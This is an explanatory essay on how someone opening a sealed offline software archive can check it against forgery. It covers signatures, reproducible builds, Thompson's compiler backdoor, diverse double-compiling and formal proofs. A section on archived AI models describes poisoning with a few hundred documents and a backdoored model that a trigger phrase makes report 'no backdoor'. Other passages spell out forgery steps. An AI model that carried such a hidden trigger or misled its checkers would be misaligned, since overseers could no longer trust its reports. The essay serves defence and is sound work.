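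It is also hard to know how much a review would catch. Educated Guesswork's *Why it's hard to trust software, but you mostly have to anyway* points out that reviewers read practically every line that goes into Chrome and Firefox, and both still ship with undetected flaws. Those reviewers work with authors who want them to understand the code. A hostile author tries to mislead them, and can use a deliberate security flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. Cox reports that in 2012 attackers replaced a few constants in the source code of Juniper Networks' VPN software, which was enough to let them decrypt customers' traffic.

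In one notorious test of this kind of review, researchers sent patches with deliberate flaws to the developers of the Linux kernel. According to SLSA's summary, review by two people caught most of them but not all. The formula should not use the resulting catch rate, perhaps somewhere above 50 percent, for every attack, because an attacker who knows how the sealer reviews software will choose a backdoor that the review is likely to miss. A sealer who read all the public source code of xz would have missed the code that activated its backdoor, and SolarWinds' own staff could have read all of Orion's stored source code without finding Sunburst. Such readers would also have needed evidence that the compiled program matched the source, which reproducible builds and formal proofs can provide.

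AI tools have made it much easier to read a million lines of code, and one of them found an accidental flaw in Sigstore in November 2026. An attacker can run the same tools on a planned backdoor and revise it until they no longer detect it.

### Archived AI models

An archive might also include an AI model, for example to help the opener read source code without an internet connection. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on data. The sealer can sign the file of weights like any other file, and anyone who checks the signature can then detect a later change to even one number. But the signature is no evidence about what the model learned in training, so if there was a 1 percent chance that the model had a hidden backdoor before the sealer signed, there is still a 1 percent chance afterward.

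Planting such a backdoor can take very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a backdoor that made a model write subtly unsafe code might need more poisoned documents.

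Screening the training data is roughly equivalent to reviewing source code, and it could fail in similar ways. An attacker who can test documents against the screen might keep rewriting the poisoned ones until they pass. A screen that judges each document separately might also miss a backdoor that the model learns only from many harmless-looking documents together.

A finished model is even harder to review, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of numbers the way a programmer reads code, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger phrase will probably never type it. The opener should be especially careful about using an archived model to look for backdoors in the archived compiler. If the same attacker tampered with both before the archive was sealed, a phrase in the compiler's source code could trigger the model to report no backdoor.

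## Why an archive cannot vouch for itself

An opener who uses an archived AI model to search an archived compiler for backdoors is checking one part of the archive with another, and the same attacker may have chosen both. The same problem arises when the disc supplies the key for its own signature, the program that checks the signature, or the only account of where the software came from. A forger who can replace one of these can usually replace them all and make them agree.

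### A forged archive number 7

Suppose the opener's only copy of the sealer's public key is the one on the case. A thief who has the disc for a night no longer needs a genuine older archive to put in its place. They can make a new archive number 7:

1. Copy the genuine files and add a backdoor to the compiler.
2. Write a note about the archive's history, with plausible names and dates.
3. Compute the digest of every file and write a new manifest m′, numbered 7 and dated 1 March 2026.
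4. Generate a new key pair, pk′ and sk′, and sign the manifest, so that s′ = Sign(sk′, m′).
5. Print pk′ on a new case.

The person opening the archive computes Verify(pk′, m′, s′) and gets 1. Every digest matches, no listed file is missing, and the note agrees with the label. The thief hasn't broken the signature scheme, because unforgeability only applies to keys the attacker didn't choose.

A cleverer check wouldn't help if it still used only the disc and its case. The opener doesn't know the sealer's key beforehand, so a check that accepts whatever an honest sealer produces has to accept any key an honest sealer might have generated. The thief can follow the same procedure with different files, and the check will accept the result. It could reject the forgery only by finding the backdoor, which would be inspecting the software rather than establishing where the disc came from. A certificate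 on the disc doesn't help if the authority's key is on the disc too, because the thief can invent an authority.

People who download software face a milder version of this problem. Educated Guesswork points out that an operating system can check that somebody signed a program, but not whether that was the right signer. An attacker with their own valid certificate can therefore pass this check, unless the user notices the wrong name.

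### The key, the checking program and the machine

To avoid relying on a key that came with the archive, the opener needs to get the sealer's key, or its digest, from a place the thief couldn't reach, such as a notebook in another building. The opener also has to compare the whole key or digest with the archive's. If they compare only the first eight hexadecimal digits of the digest, the thief can find a matching key by generating about 4 billion key pairs, which is feasible on an ordinary computer. Matching all 64 digits of a SHA-256 digest would take about 2^256 attempts. The opener still has to trust that somebody copied the right key into the notebook, that nobody has altered it since, and that the sealer kept the private key safe.

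An opener with the right key can still be fooled by running the checking program supplied on the disc. The thief's version can ignore the key the opener types in and display "valid". The opener might test the program by changing one bit in a copy of the disc and running the program on that copy. This would expose a program that approves everything, but the thief can write one that checks every disc correctly except the forged one.

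The remedy is to use a verifier from another source, or better, two verifiers by different authors. The person opening the archive must still trust those authors, whoever delivered the programs, the compilers that built them, and the earlier compilers that built those compilers.

Finally, a compromised computer can defeat an honest verifier that has the right key. It can give the verifier clean files and install different ones, or change the result displayed on the screen. The opener can't rule this out by having the computer compute a digest of its operating system, because that same operating system would produce the digest. According to Educated Guesswork, there is no meaningful way to find out what software a device is running without trusting the device.

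The opener needs a computer to read the disc, and computing the hash by hand would take too long. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes, with 64 steps per block, so it takes about one step per byte. At one step a minute, hashing a 10-megabyte kernel with pencil and paper would take 19 years of nonstop work.

A more practical choice is a computer the attacker never had a chance to touch. Storing an unused computer with the archive is convenient, but a thief who opens the safe can tamper with both, so it is better to keep the computer elsewhere. Whoever opens the archive can also compute the digests on three computers from different makers. Different results mean at least one computer is faulty or compromised, but matching results don't rule out an attacker who controls all three.

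### Names that contain a digest

Some systems include a digest of a thing in its name, so that anyone who has the name can check the thing. Mazières, Kaminsky and colleagues (1999) called these names self-certifying in *Separating key management from file system security*. Their system, SFS, gives people access to files on distant servers over the internet. Each file's name contains Location:HostID, where Location is the server's internet address and HostID is a digest of that address and the server's public key. The HostID is 32 characters long and omits the letters l and o and the digits 1 and 0 because people confuse them.

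When someone uses such a name, their computer asks the server for its public key, computes the digest and compares it with the HostID. The server must then prove it holds the matching private key. Even an attacker who controls the whole network can only delay the connection or hide the server. SFS used SHA-1, a hash function for which researchers have since found collisions, so a new system would need a stronger one.

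Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, applies the same idea to contents. Its identifier for a file includes a digest of the file, and its identifier for a folder depends on the names and identifiers of everything inside, like the root of a Merkle tree. Anyone who has a file's identifier can get the file from any server, even an untrusted one, and check that it matches.

The owner of a key can publish new files under a name based on that key, and so can a thief who steals it. A name based on contents refers to only one version, and even the sealer can't change that. If the opener has the digest of archive number 7's manifest, a thief who stole the key in August can't use it to forge that archive. But an opener who has only the digest for archive number 5 can't use it to recognise anything newer.

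Both kinds prove whether the thing matches its name, but the opener still needs a trustworthy source for the name, since the thief can compute a correct one for the forged disc and print it on the case. Mazières and colleagues designed SFS with this in mind, writing that it "doesn't care why users believe this pathname". They asked whether the design only moved the problem, and answered by describing several ways to get a name. For example, an administrator can install it on every computer, or a user can retrieve it with a password. One server can also link to another by its self-certifying name, so a user who starts with one good name can reach many others, as long as the owners of the servers along the way are honest.

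An archive can't practically contain its own digest, because adding the digest would change the archive and therefore its digest. Whoever seals the archive has to record the digest elsewhere, ideally somewhere that a person who steals the disc can't reach.

### Trust on first use

SSH, a system for remote logins, often has no outside source for a server's key. The first time someone connects, their computer stores whatever key the server presents, and it warns them if a later connection uses a different one. Educated Guesswork compares this approach, called trust on first use, to automatic software updates, where a genuine first copy of a program can check the publisher's signature on every later version.

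A branch office could do the same with archives. It receives archive number 5 in 2024, copies the key into a notebook and uses that key to check archive number 7 in 2026. A forged number 7 signed with a new key fails the check. But if number 5 was the forgery, the notebook contains the thief's key, and the genuine number 7 fails instead. In both cases the office learns that the two archives have different signers, but not which signer is the real one.

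This is still useful, because the forger has to supply the first disc and then intercept every genuine disc afterward. It also lets people choose when to take the risk. Suppose the chance of receiving a forged disc was 1 percent in 2024, when few people had a reason to make one, and 20 percent during an attack in 2026. An opener who relies on a key saved in 2024 took the 1 percent risk, while one who has no saved key and first receives a disc during the attack faces the 20 percent risk.

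### Asking a source about itself

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that using reason to prove that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar would both say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* traces the modern debate about such reasoning to William Alston.

In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), Alston distinguished two kinds of circular argument. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. It is epistemically circular if the conclusion isn't a premise but people have to rely on it to accept the premises. Suppose someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and a second person looks and confirms it. After many such checks, with 97 percent of the beliefs correct, they conclude that the senses are reliable. That conclusion was never a premise, but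 they used their senses in every check. Checking with a camera would still depend on the senses, because somebody has to look at the photographs.

An opener who relies on the case reasons in the same way: the signature verifies under this key, the case identifies the key as the sealer's, so the disc came from the sealer. Only someone who already trusts the case has a reason to accept that the key is the sealer's.

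In a well-known example from Jonathan Vogel (2000), Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's fuel gauge works. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many readings she has a perfect record for the gauge, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Vogel called this bootstrapping. Someone opening the archive does the same if they run the disc's own verifier on a thousand files, believe each result, and conclude that the verifier was right a thousand times.

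Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, explains the problem with this using an old principle that an investigation can't support a claim if it could never have undermined it. In his example, a king wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell stories of his conquests. If the jester has none, he must invent convincing ones, so the king will hear the same sort of stories either way. He learns nothing from them, even if they happen to be true. A competent forger puts the person opening the disc in the king's position, because the internal checks will succeed whether or not the disc is genuine.

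A more direct approach is to ask the source whether it is reliable. In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines Raymond visiting an island of knights, who answer correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight, and the stranger says yes, as would any knave and half the fools. If Raymond initially thought the three types equally likely, the chance that the stranger is a knight rises from 33 to 40 percent, and so does the chance that he is a knave. A "no" would have been far more informative, because only a fool could give that answer.

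Barnett argues, with some qualifications, that it is a mistake to trust a doubtful source about anything, and that trusting it about itself is not especially bad. If he is right, someone who doubts the disc should be as wary of a note on it about where the compiler came from as of the key on its case.

Some philosophers defend circular reasoning, and Alston thought it could justify a belief. Suppose people may believe what they see unless they have a strong reason not to, and don't first have to prove that their eyes are reliable. Then each observation of a goldfinch is justified, and the conclusion drawn from many of them can be justified too. If people had to prove a source reliable before using it, they would need another source for the proof, and then another, and might end up knowing nothing. Bondy disagrees in *Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure*, arguing that the premises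 of such arguments don't pass their justification on to the conclusion.

Even Alston's view gives the opener little help. He accepted that a circular argument can't rationally persuade someone who really doubts the source, and an opener has good reason for doubt after an attack. He was also mainly concerned with basic sources, where every good argument for trusting the source depends on the source itself. The senses are an example, because nobody can learn about the physical world without them. But Roxanne can check her fuel gauge with a dipstick, and the opener can ask the sealer for the key in person.

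Circular checks can still catch accidents. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Alvin Goldman's suggestion that if eyesight were randomly unreliable, people would notice the contradictions. Similarly, a scratched disc will probably fail its own checks, even if the key used to check it came from the disc's case. The checks are weak only against someone who deliberately makes everything consistent.

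### Could a long history be too costly to forge?

The best objection is that a large archive is hard to fake. Suppose the disc also holds twenty years of the compiler's development, including 50,000 versions, bug reports, and arguments between programmers who later changed their minds. A forger would have to invent all of it without contradictions.

But a forger who has the genuine archive can copy nearly everything. They can add a backdoor to the newest version and leave the other 49,999 alone, or insert it at version 40,000 to make it look older. In Git, a common system for storing such histories, each version includes the digest of the one before, so the earlier insertion means recomputing about 10,000 digests, which a computer can do quickly. The forger also has to replace any developers' signatures on the altered versions, along with the matching public keys on the disc. To expose the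 forgery, an opener would need outside evidence, and even one of those developers' keys obtained from elsewhere could be enough.

The objection is stronger when the forger has no genuine copy and little time. Rejecting inconsistent discs, like a sealer's review, lowers the risk only to the extent that it catches bad discs, so it helps little if most forgers can produce a consistent history. A hostile AI that can write code and correspondence in bulk probably can, so the opener can't assume a forgery is impractical just because it would have taken a team of people years.

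An attacker can also have a real, consistent history. Jia Tan spent more than two years sending useful patches to xz before adding the backdoor.

### The Donation of Constantine

Historians have long had to judge documents by their contents. The most famous forgery in European history is probably the Donation of Constantine, in which the Roman emperor appears to give Pope Sylvester I control of Rome, all of Italy and the western provinces. Someone forged it in the eighth century, about four hundred years after Constantine. Almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it.

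In 1440 Lorenzo Valla's *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (English translation, 1922) showed that the Donation was false. The document refers to Roman officials as "satraps", a title for Persian governors. It also records that Constantine had placed the finished page on the body of Saint Peter, and Valla asked how a document could report what happened to it after it was written. Valla had a motive to attack the Donation, because he was secretary to a king in conflict with the pope, but this mattered little since readers could check his arguments against the text. The philosopher Nicholas of Cusa had made some of the same arguments about seven years earlier.

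An opener can look for similar mistakes. If a disc dated 1 March 2026 contains a compiler feature that came out in May, something is wrong. To notice, the opener has to know when the feature came out, just as Valla had to know how Romans of Constantine's time wrote. Finding no mistakes proves much less. A better-educated forger would have avoided "satraps", and anyone could learn to avoid it by reading Valla's book. Fedeli, in *How to prove my Written Artefact is not a forgery?*, describes this as a loop of "better sensors, better forgers" and notes that forgers could use AI to imitate the quirks of old manuscripts. A software forger can run the opener's own checks and correct every error before delivering the disc.

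Fedeli also reports Umberto Eco's observation that experts have strong arguments for identifying forgeries but weaker criteria for proving authenticity. One forger wrote a supposedly early Quran fragment on old, recycled parchment, but the letter shapes and the placement of the vowel marks exposed the forgery. A forged archive can likewise consist almost entirely of genuine old files.

Suspicious features don't always prove forgery. Scholars doubted a genuine manuscript now in Cambridge partly because they linked it to a man who lived in Birmingham, an industrial city where someone could have made a fake. Fedeli later established that it came from Saint Catherine's monastery in Sinai. Likewise, a wrong date in a manifest may only mean that the sealer's clock was wrong.

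*New Disciplines of Authenticity and Authority* (2019) examines a dispute among European scholars around 1700 over how to judge old records. The French monk Jean Mabillon compared a document's materials and wording with those of specimens he knew to be authentic. German legal scholars gave more weight to whether the document came from a ruler's official archive. Both methods relied on something outside the document. For archive number 7, that could be a compiler that the person opening the archive already knows to be genuine, or a reliable record of who has held the disc since March.

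## Checking the software by rebuilding it or proving properties of it

An opener who can't tell whether the sealer was honest can examine the software instead. Suppose archive number 7 includes both the kernel's source code and the compiled kernel. The opener can compile the source on a blank computer and compare the result bit by bit with the kernel on the disc. This comparison doesn't depend on who signed the disc, so it could replace some of the trust in the sealer.

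### Reproducible builds

Two honest people who compile the same source code often get different output. The goal is a reproducible build, which Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, defines in the usual way as one where anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can make an identical copy of the result. The build environment includes the exact versions of the compiler and libraries.

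Timestamps are the most common obstacle, and Levsen lists them six times before any other cause. If a program records when it was compiled, builds made at 10:00 and 10:05 have different digests, and comparing the digests doesn't reveal whether the difference is a timestamp or a backdoor. Other builds record the name of the folder or the user. Developers fix these problems one by one, for example by using the date of the last source code change instead of the current time.

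Debian has done this for most of its software. When its servers compile a package, they record the versions of the tools and libraries they used. A separate service fetches those versions, repeats the build and compares the result with the package that Debian distributes. In May 2026, it could reproduce 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs in forky, Debian's next release. That month Debian also began to keep new packages out of the release if the service can't reproduce them, although developers can ask for exceptions. Reproducible Builds, the project that coordinates this work, runs a stricter test that varies the build conditions, and 95.4 percent of forky's packages passed it.

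The remaining few percent still matter because an attacker needs only one package that can't be reproduced. On one computer that Levsen checked, 60 of 2,268 packages were not reproducible. For trixie, the release before forky, the service could reproduce 95.6 percent of the main packages but only 82.7 percent of the much smaller group of security updates.

Rebuilds match less often in other collections. *No Snake Oil*, by Dietrich, Sun and colleagues, examined 12,180 popular releases of Python packages, according to the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026). Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files in only 15.4 and 19.1 percent of their rebuilds. The researchers then wrote a program that ignores differences they consider harmless, which raised the figures to 60.2 and 78.9 percent. Anyone who uses the program has to trust its rules about which differences are harmless.

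Archived software can also become harder to rebuild as it ages. The same report describes a study of F-Droid, a collection of open-source Android apps. Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. They could build 83 percent, and 94 percent of those were still identical, so they reproduced about 78 percent overall. Missing dependencies caused 76 percent of the failed builds, which is another reason to store every tool and library on the disc.

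A match is good evidence that a program was built from this source code with these tools. A rebuild from SolarWinds' clean source code would not have matched the Orion update that contained the Sunburst backdoor. But as Levsen points out, building reproducibly does not make insecure software secure. A rebuild of the malicious version of keyv could have matched, because the malware was in the source code.

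It also matters which copy of the source code people use. Rebuilding xz from its release file, for example, would have included the code that activated the backdoor. Finding such additions requires comparing the release with the project's development history. The July report describes VCAligner, a tool for this that matches files by content. Its developers tested 2,984 Python packages and found that relying on version labels failed for about 15 percent of them, leaving more than 10 million changes to check. VCAligner cut the number of changes to under 65,000.

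Someone with an internet connection can let other people rebuild the software. Levsen urges more people to run rebuilding services, so that users don't have to rely only on his. In June 2026 Reproducible Builds described repro-threshold, which can restrict a Debian computer to reproducible packages. An opener without a connection has to rebuild the software alone, probably with the compiler on the disc.

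### A compiler that hides its own backdoor

The definition of a reproducible build requires everyone to use the same compiler. Debian's rebuilding service follows this rule by repeating Debian's own process with the same tools. If that compiler adds a backdoor to the kernel, every rebuilt kernel will contain the backdoor and every comparison will succeed.

Reading the compiler's source code may not reveal the backdoor. Paul Karger and Roger Schell explained why in their 1974 security review of Multics, an early operating system, for the US Air Force. People usually compile a new version of a compiler with the old version, so a backdoor in the old one can copy itself into the new one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made the idea famous with a lecture in 1983, which he published the next year. His attack has three steps:

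1. Add two pieces of code to the compiler's source. One recognises the login program and adds a secret password to it. The other recognises the compiler's own source code and adds both pieces to it.
2. Compile this source code and install the resulting compiler.
3. Delete both pieces from the source code.

Although the source code is now clean, the installed compiler puts both pieces back whenever someone uses it to compile that source. To do this, the compiler must contain a copy of the added text, and Thompson showed how to write a program that prints its own source code.

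Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) describes Thompson's program, which he provided when asked. It has 99 lines of code and a 20-line script, and dates from 1975 or shortly before. Cox ran it on a simulated computer with a version of Unix from that time. The clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the subverted one 12,918. When Cox compiled the compiler's clean source code with the subverted compiler, the result was again 12,918 bytes. He then compiled the login program from clean source and logged in with full control of the system using the secret password, "codenih".

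The first two subverted compilers differed in six bytes because each contained the name of its source file. After one more round, they were identical. Two people could therefore rebuild this compiler separately from clean source code and get identical results.

Thompson had also tried the attack on colleagues at Bell Labs. A bug made the compiler grow a little each time it compiled itself, and they noticed this and eventually got rid of the backdoor. A more careful attacker wouldn't leave that clue. Cox wrote a modern version of the attack for the Go language that also survives recompilation from clean source.

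### Diverse double-compiling

David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. He calls it diverse double-compiling because it compiles the source code twice and uses a second, independent compiler.

Write C(s) for the program that compiler C produces from source code s. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T the independent compiler. The tester first checks that A reproduces itself, so that A(s) = A, and then does the following:

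1. Compile the source code with the independent compiler, giving X = T(s).
2. Compile the same source code again with the result, giving Y = X(s).
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will usually look very different, because different compilers translate the same source code into different machine instructions. But if A really was compiled from s, both programs do what s specifies, and both should translate any given source code the same way. So X(s) should equal A(s), which is A.

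Now suppose A is Thompson's compiler. T doesn't contain his backdoor, so it translates the clean source code into a clean compiler X. X then compiles the same source code into the clean 10,724-byte version. The suspect compiler has 12,918 bytes, so the comparison fails. The tester doesn't have to know what the backdoor does or where it is.

The test depends on several assumptions. T must be able to compile s, so a Java compiler can't directly test one written in C. The source code must also mean the same thing to both compilers, so it can't rely on a quirk of either. A must be deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input and settings. T doesn't have to be deterministic, and it can be slow or produce code for a different type of processor, as long as the tester can run that code.

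The most important assumption is that T doesn't contain a backdoor that affects the test in the same way. T can be malicious and still compile s correctly, for example if it adds a secret password only to login programs. It would defeat the test only if it recognised the source code of A and added a backdoor that made Y match A exactly. The same applies to the operating system and the program that compares the files.

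*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes how Wheeler applied the method to the Tiny C Compiler in 2005. That version of the method worked only for compilers that compile themselves. Many compilers are built with a different "parent" compiler, such as an earlier version. For these, the 2009 method first compiles the parent's source code with T, then uses the result to compile A's source code.

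The dissertation includes a formal proof of the method and tests on four compilers: a small C compiler, a small Lisp compiler, a deliberately corrupted copy of the Lisp compiler, and GCC, a large, widely used C compiler. The GCC test showed that the method works on a program of realistic size, and the test on the corrupted compiler showed that the method can catch an attack.

A mismatch doesn't prove an attack, because a timestamp or a bug in T can also cause one. A match means that people can learn what the compiler does by reading its source code, which is much easier than reading machine instructions, but it doesn't show that the compiler is harmless. If the November 2025 backdoor in archive number 7's compiler is in the source code, the compiler will still pass.

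### Does trust only move to the second compiler?

When Wheeler announced the dissertation on a mailing list, the security researcher Gadi Evron praised it but objected that the problem continues up and down the chain until eventually people take something on blind faith (Evron, 2009, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*). The tester has to trust the second compiler and the system it runs on.

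Wheeler agreed that people must eventually accept some components as trustworthy enough, but denied that this was blind faith. Testers use T to check A, rather than replacing A with T and trusting T completely, so an attacker has to subvert both. He added that testers can treat the whole operating system as part of the "compiler" and check all of it, given the source code and enough time.

The test is useful even though, as Evron rightly says, it ends with something nobody has checked. If each compiler independently has a 5 percent chance of carrying a backdoor that could fool the test, the chance that both do is 0.25 percent, and the two backdoors would also have to produce the same bits. Wheeler adds that the defender can choose T after the attack. An attacker who altered archive number 7's compiler in November 2025 would have had to guess which compiler someone would use to test it in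 August 2026.

Independence is the weak point, especially against a hostile AI that had access to many software suppliers, which could have changed several popular compilers in the same month. A forger who supplies the disc can also put two matching bad compilers on it. So the opener should get T by another route, and preferably use several. Good choices include a compiler from before the attacker existed and a small one that the opener, or someone they trust, wrote for the purpose. Cox notes that T can be very slow and limited, because it only has to get through the test.

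### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach is to avoid ready-made compilers altogether. The developers of Go took a step in this direction by always building each version of their compiler with an earlier one. Anyone can use Go 1.4, which is written in C, to build Go 1.5, and continue from there. No version has to compile itself, so a backdoor that exists only in a compiled copy of Go can't carry over into a compiler built this way. But building Go 1.4 still requires a C compiler.

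Projects such as stage0 start much further back, with a seed, which is a program so small that a person can check every byte. The seed in stage0, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the corresponding bytes. For a common type of PC processor, it is 357 bytes long, or 714 digits, which fit on half a printed page. Someone with the processor's manual can work out by hand what each instruction does.

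With hex0, the user can build a slightly better tool from readable source code, then use that tool to build the next. The early tools let programmers name places in a program instead of counting bytes. Later steps add a compiler for a small part of the C language and then GNU Mes, which can build the Tiny C Compiler. The Tiny C Compiler can build an old version of GCC, which can build newer ones.

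The developers of Guix, a system for installing and managing software, announced in 2023 that they had connected more than 22,000 packages to the 357-byte seed in this way. In 2019, their builds still started from about 250 megabytes of compiled programs. Guix still uses a ready-made interpreter to direct the early steps and an existing Linux kernel to run them. A separate project, live-bootstrap, automates the route from the seed to a modern version of GCC and can start on a computer without an operating system. Seeds and double-compiling also work well together, and Wheeler discusses GNU Mes as a practical use of his test.

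For archive number 7, the sealer could store all the source code on the disc and print the 714 digits in the notebook kept in another building. The opener would then have a starting point that doesn't depend on the disc, but would still need a device to load the bytes they encode into a computer's memory unchanged.

The opener also has to trust the source code, which takes much more work to check than the seed. GCC alone has millions of lines, and the route passes through several old compilers that few people have studied recently. A backdoor in the source code of any of these compilers could spread to everything built later. Starting from a seed doesn't check the computer's processor or firmware, which carry out every step.

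### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is the best example of an archive's contents supplying evidence about themselves. Someone writes a specification, which states precisely what a program must or must not do, and a proof that the program always meets it. A small program called a proof checker then checks every step of the proof. A forger can make a key, a manifest and a long history agree with one another, but can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. Testing can't replace the proof, because even a program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to test.

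It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of AI language models because the checker rejects any nonsense a model writes, and the model has to try again. Unlike the jester's stories in Titelbaum's example, a proof check would turn out differently if the claim about the program were false.

Until recently, most software took too much work to verify. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took some 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, released proofs for 123 open-source libraries. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into mathematical specifications, then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other programs call the libraries, would not cause crashes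 under stated conditions. Rocq, an independent checker, verified the proofs.

Claude found hundreds of bugs, fixed them and wrote new proofs for the fixed software. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, the kind of flaw that ordinary tests had missed for years.

The two projects proved different things, so comparing their costs directly would exaggerate the progress. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification describes. The new proofs cover much narrower properties, and only for programs that do one thing at a time on a simulated RISC-V processor, in a simplified version of Linux. Thompson's login program could pass such a proof, because accepting "codenih" as a password doesn't make it crash. The proofs are more useful against an attacker who plants a memory error that looks like an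 honest mistake.

Proofs can also guard against a subverted compiler if they cover the compiled program. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a verified C compiler, among the first major successes in the field. But CompCert's proof is about its source code, which another compiler has to turn into a runnable program. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this gap by working directly with the machine instructions.

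Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, proved properties of a whole operating system kernel. The kernel was xv6, a small teaching kernel whose 6,657 lines of source code compile to 8,725 instructions. Their theorems are about the compiled file, so nobody has to trust the compiler that made it. One theorem covers what a user sees. If someone types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that, apart from certain error messages, even if the power fails or several processors run at once.

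The two researchers and their AI agents finished in 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and found 11 bugs in xv6. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of xv6, but people don't have to read it because Rocq checks it.

If an opener had such a proof for the kernel on archive number 7, they could check it without knowing who sealed the disc. They would learn that no backdoor in the kernel can break the proven rules, though one could still do harm that the rules don't cover. For example, the xv6 theorems don't rule out one program's data leaking to another, and they don't guarantee that the system will ever respond.

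### The specification, the checker and the hardware

The opener has to decide what "safe" means before a proof can help. Suppose the specification for a login program requires it to accept everyone who types the right password. Thompson's version meets that requirement, and fails only if the specification also requires the program to reject everyone else. A dishonest sealer could supply the weaker specification with a valid proof, so the opener needs to read the specification or get it from someone they trust.

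Anthropic's recent bug-finding tests show how much a good specification helps. The researchers gave an AI model the source code of programs with 21 known bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026). When the model had to work out which rules the programs should follow, it found 11 bugs by reviewing the code and 8 by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers supplied the rules, it found 20 by review and 21 by proof. These were accidental bugs, and some may have been in the model's training data. An attacker who writes the source code would also try to mislead a reviewer about what the rules are.

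A proof can rest on a false assumption. An attacker who adds the assumption that 0 = 1 can prove any statement, and the checker will accept the proof. The Ethereum Foundation's list of what people still have to trust in one of its verification projects includes the specification, the theorem statements, any extra assumptions, and the tools that translate programs into the checker's language. Even a standard specification can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the official description of the RISC-V processor and had to correct it for their own proof.

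Like the program that checks signatures, the proof checker must come from outside the disc. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that programmers have written the core of Lean, another proof checker, in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. The article offers this as a response to the concern that having one computer check another's work sounds circular.

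The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 was a hard test of this approach, because its 17 million lines are too many for anyone to read. Volunteers ran it through several checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the volunteers used an inert copy, which kept the checkers away from any malicious code in the original files. Anyone opening an archive that contains a proof should also check an inert copy, because the accompanying files can contain programs that run during the check.

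One of the volunteers also rebuilt the project on a computer without a network connection and got an identical proof file of more than 61.5 billion bytes, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The volunteers confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a trick like adding 0 = 1 as an axiom. The communities behind Lean certified the statement as well as the proof, since a correct proof of a slightly different statement would have been worthless.

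A proof about software assumes that the processor follows its instructions correctly. Researchers can prove this for a processor's design. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a proof that one small RISC-V design performs the same memory operations as its official specification for any sequence of instructions. But the person opening the archive has a manufactured chip, which someone may have changed at the factory. Wheeler cites a sabotaged processor called A2, which researchers demonstrated in 2016. The attack can require just one extra gate, the smallest working part of a chip's logic, and a single factory employee could add it.

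People could in principle check a chip against its design, but this is much harder than comparing two copies of a program, and manufacturers often can't legally obtain the full designs of the parts they use. Wheeler mentions an X-ray technique that may be able to map a whole chip without damaging it.

Firmware is another risk. In December 2026, Help Net Security reported a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a component that computer chips use to check their own firmware. The flaw could allow Caliptra to run unverified firmware.

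As with computing digests, the opener can reduce these risks by repeating the rebuild on computers from different makers. If each rebuild uses the same source code and compiles it for the same type of machine, the results should be identical.

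## Outside witnesses: timestamps, public logs and scattered copies

Rebuilding the kernel on archive number 7 can show that it matches its source code, but not when the sealer signed the disc or whether a branch office received the same one. To learn either, the opener needs an external anchor, meaning evidence about an archive, received by a route the forger didn't control.

The notebook in another building is an external anchor if the thief got into only the safe. A photocopy of the notebook page inside the safe isn't one, because a thief who forges the disc can forge the photocopy too. Whether an item is a good anchor also depends on the attacker. A web page is a good anchor against a burglar but a poor one against a hostile AI on the organisation's network, which can alter the page on its way to the screen.

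Anchors differ in what they prove, whom the opener must trust, and whether anyone can check them after networks have failed. A phone call to the sealer can settle many questions, but only if the phones work and the sealer is honest and still alive. A digest in an old newspaper settles only one, but the opener can look it up in a library.

### Linked timestamps

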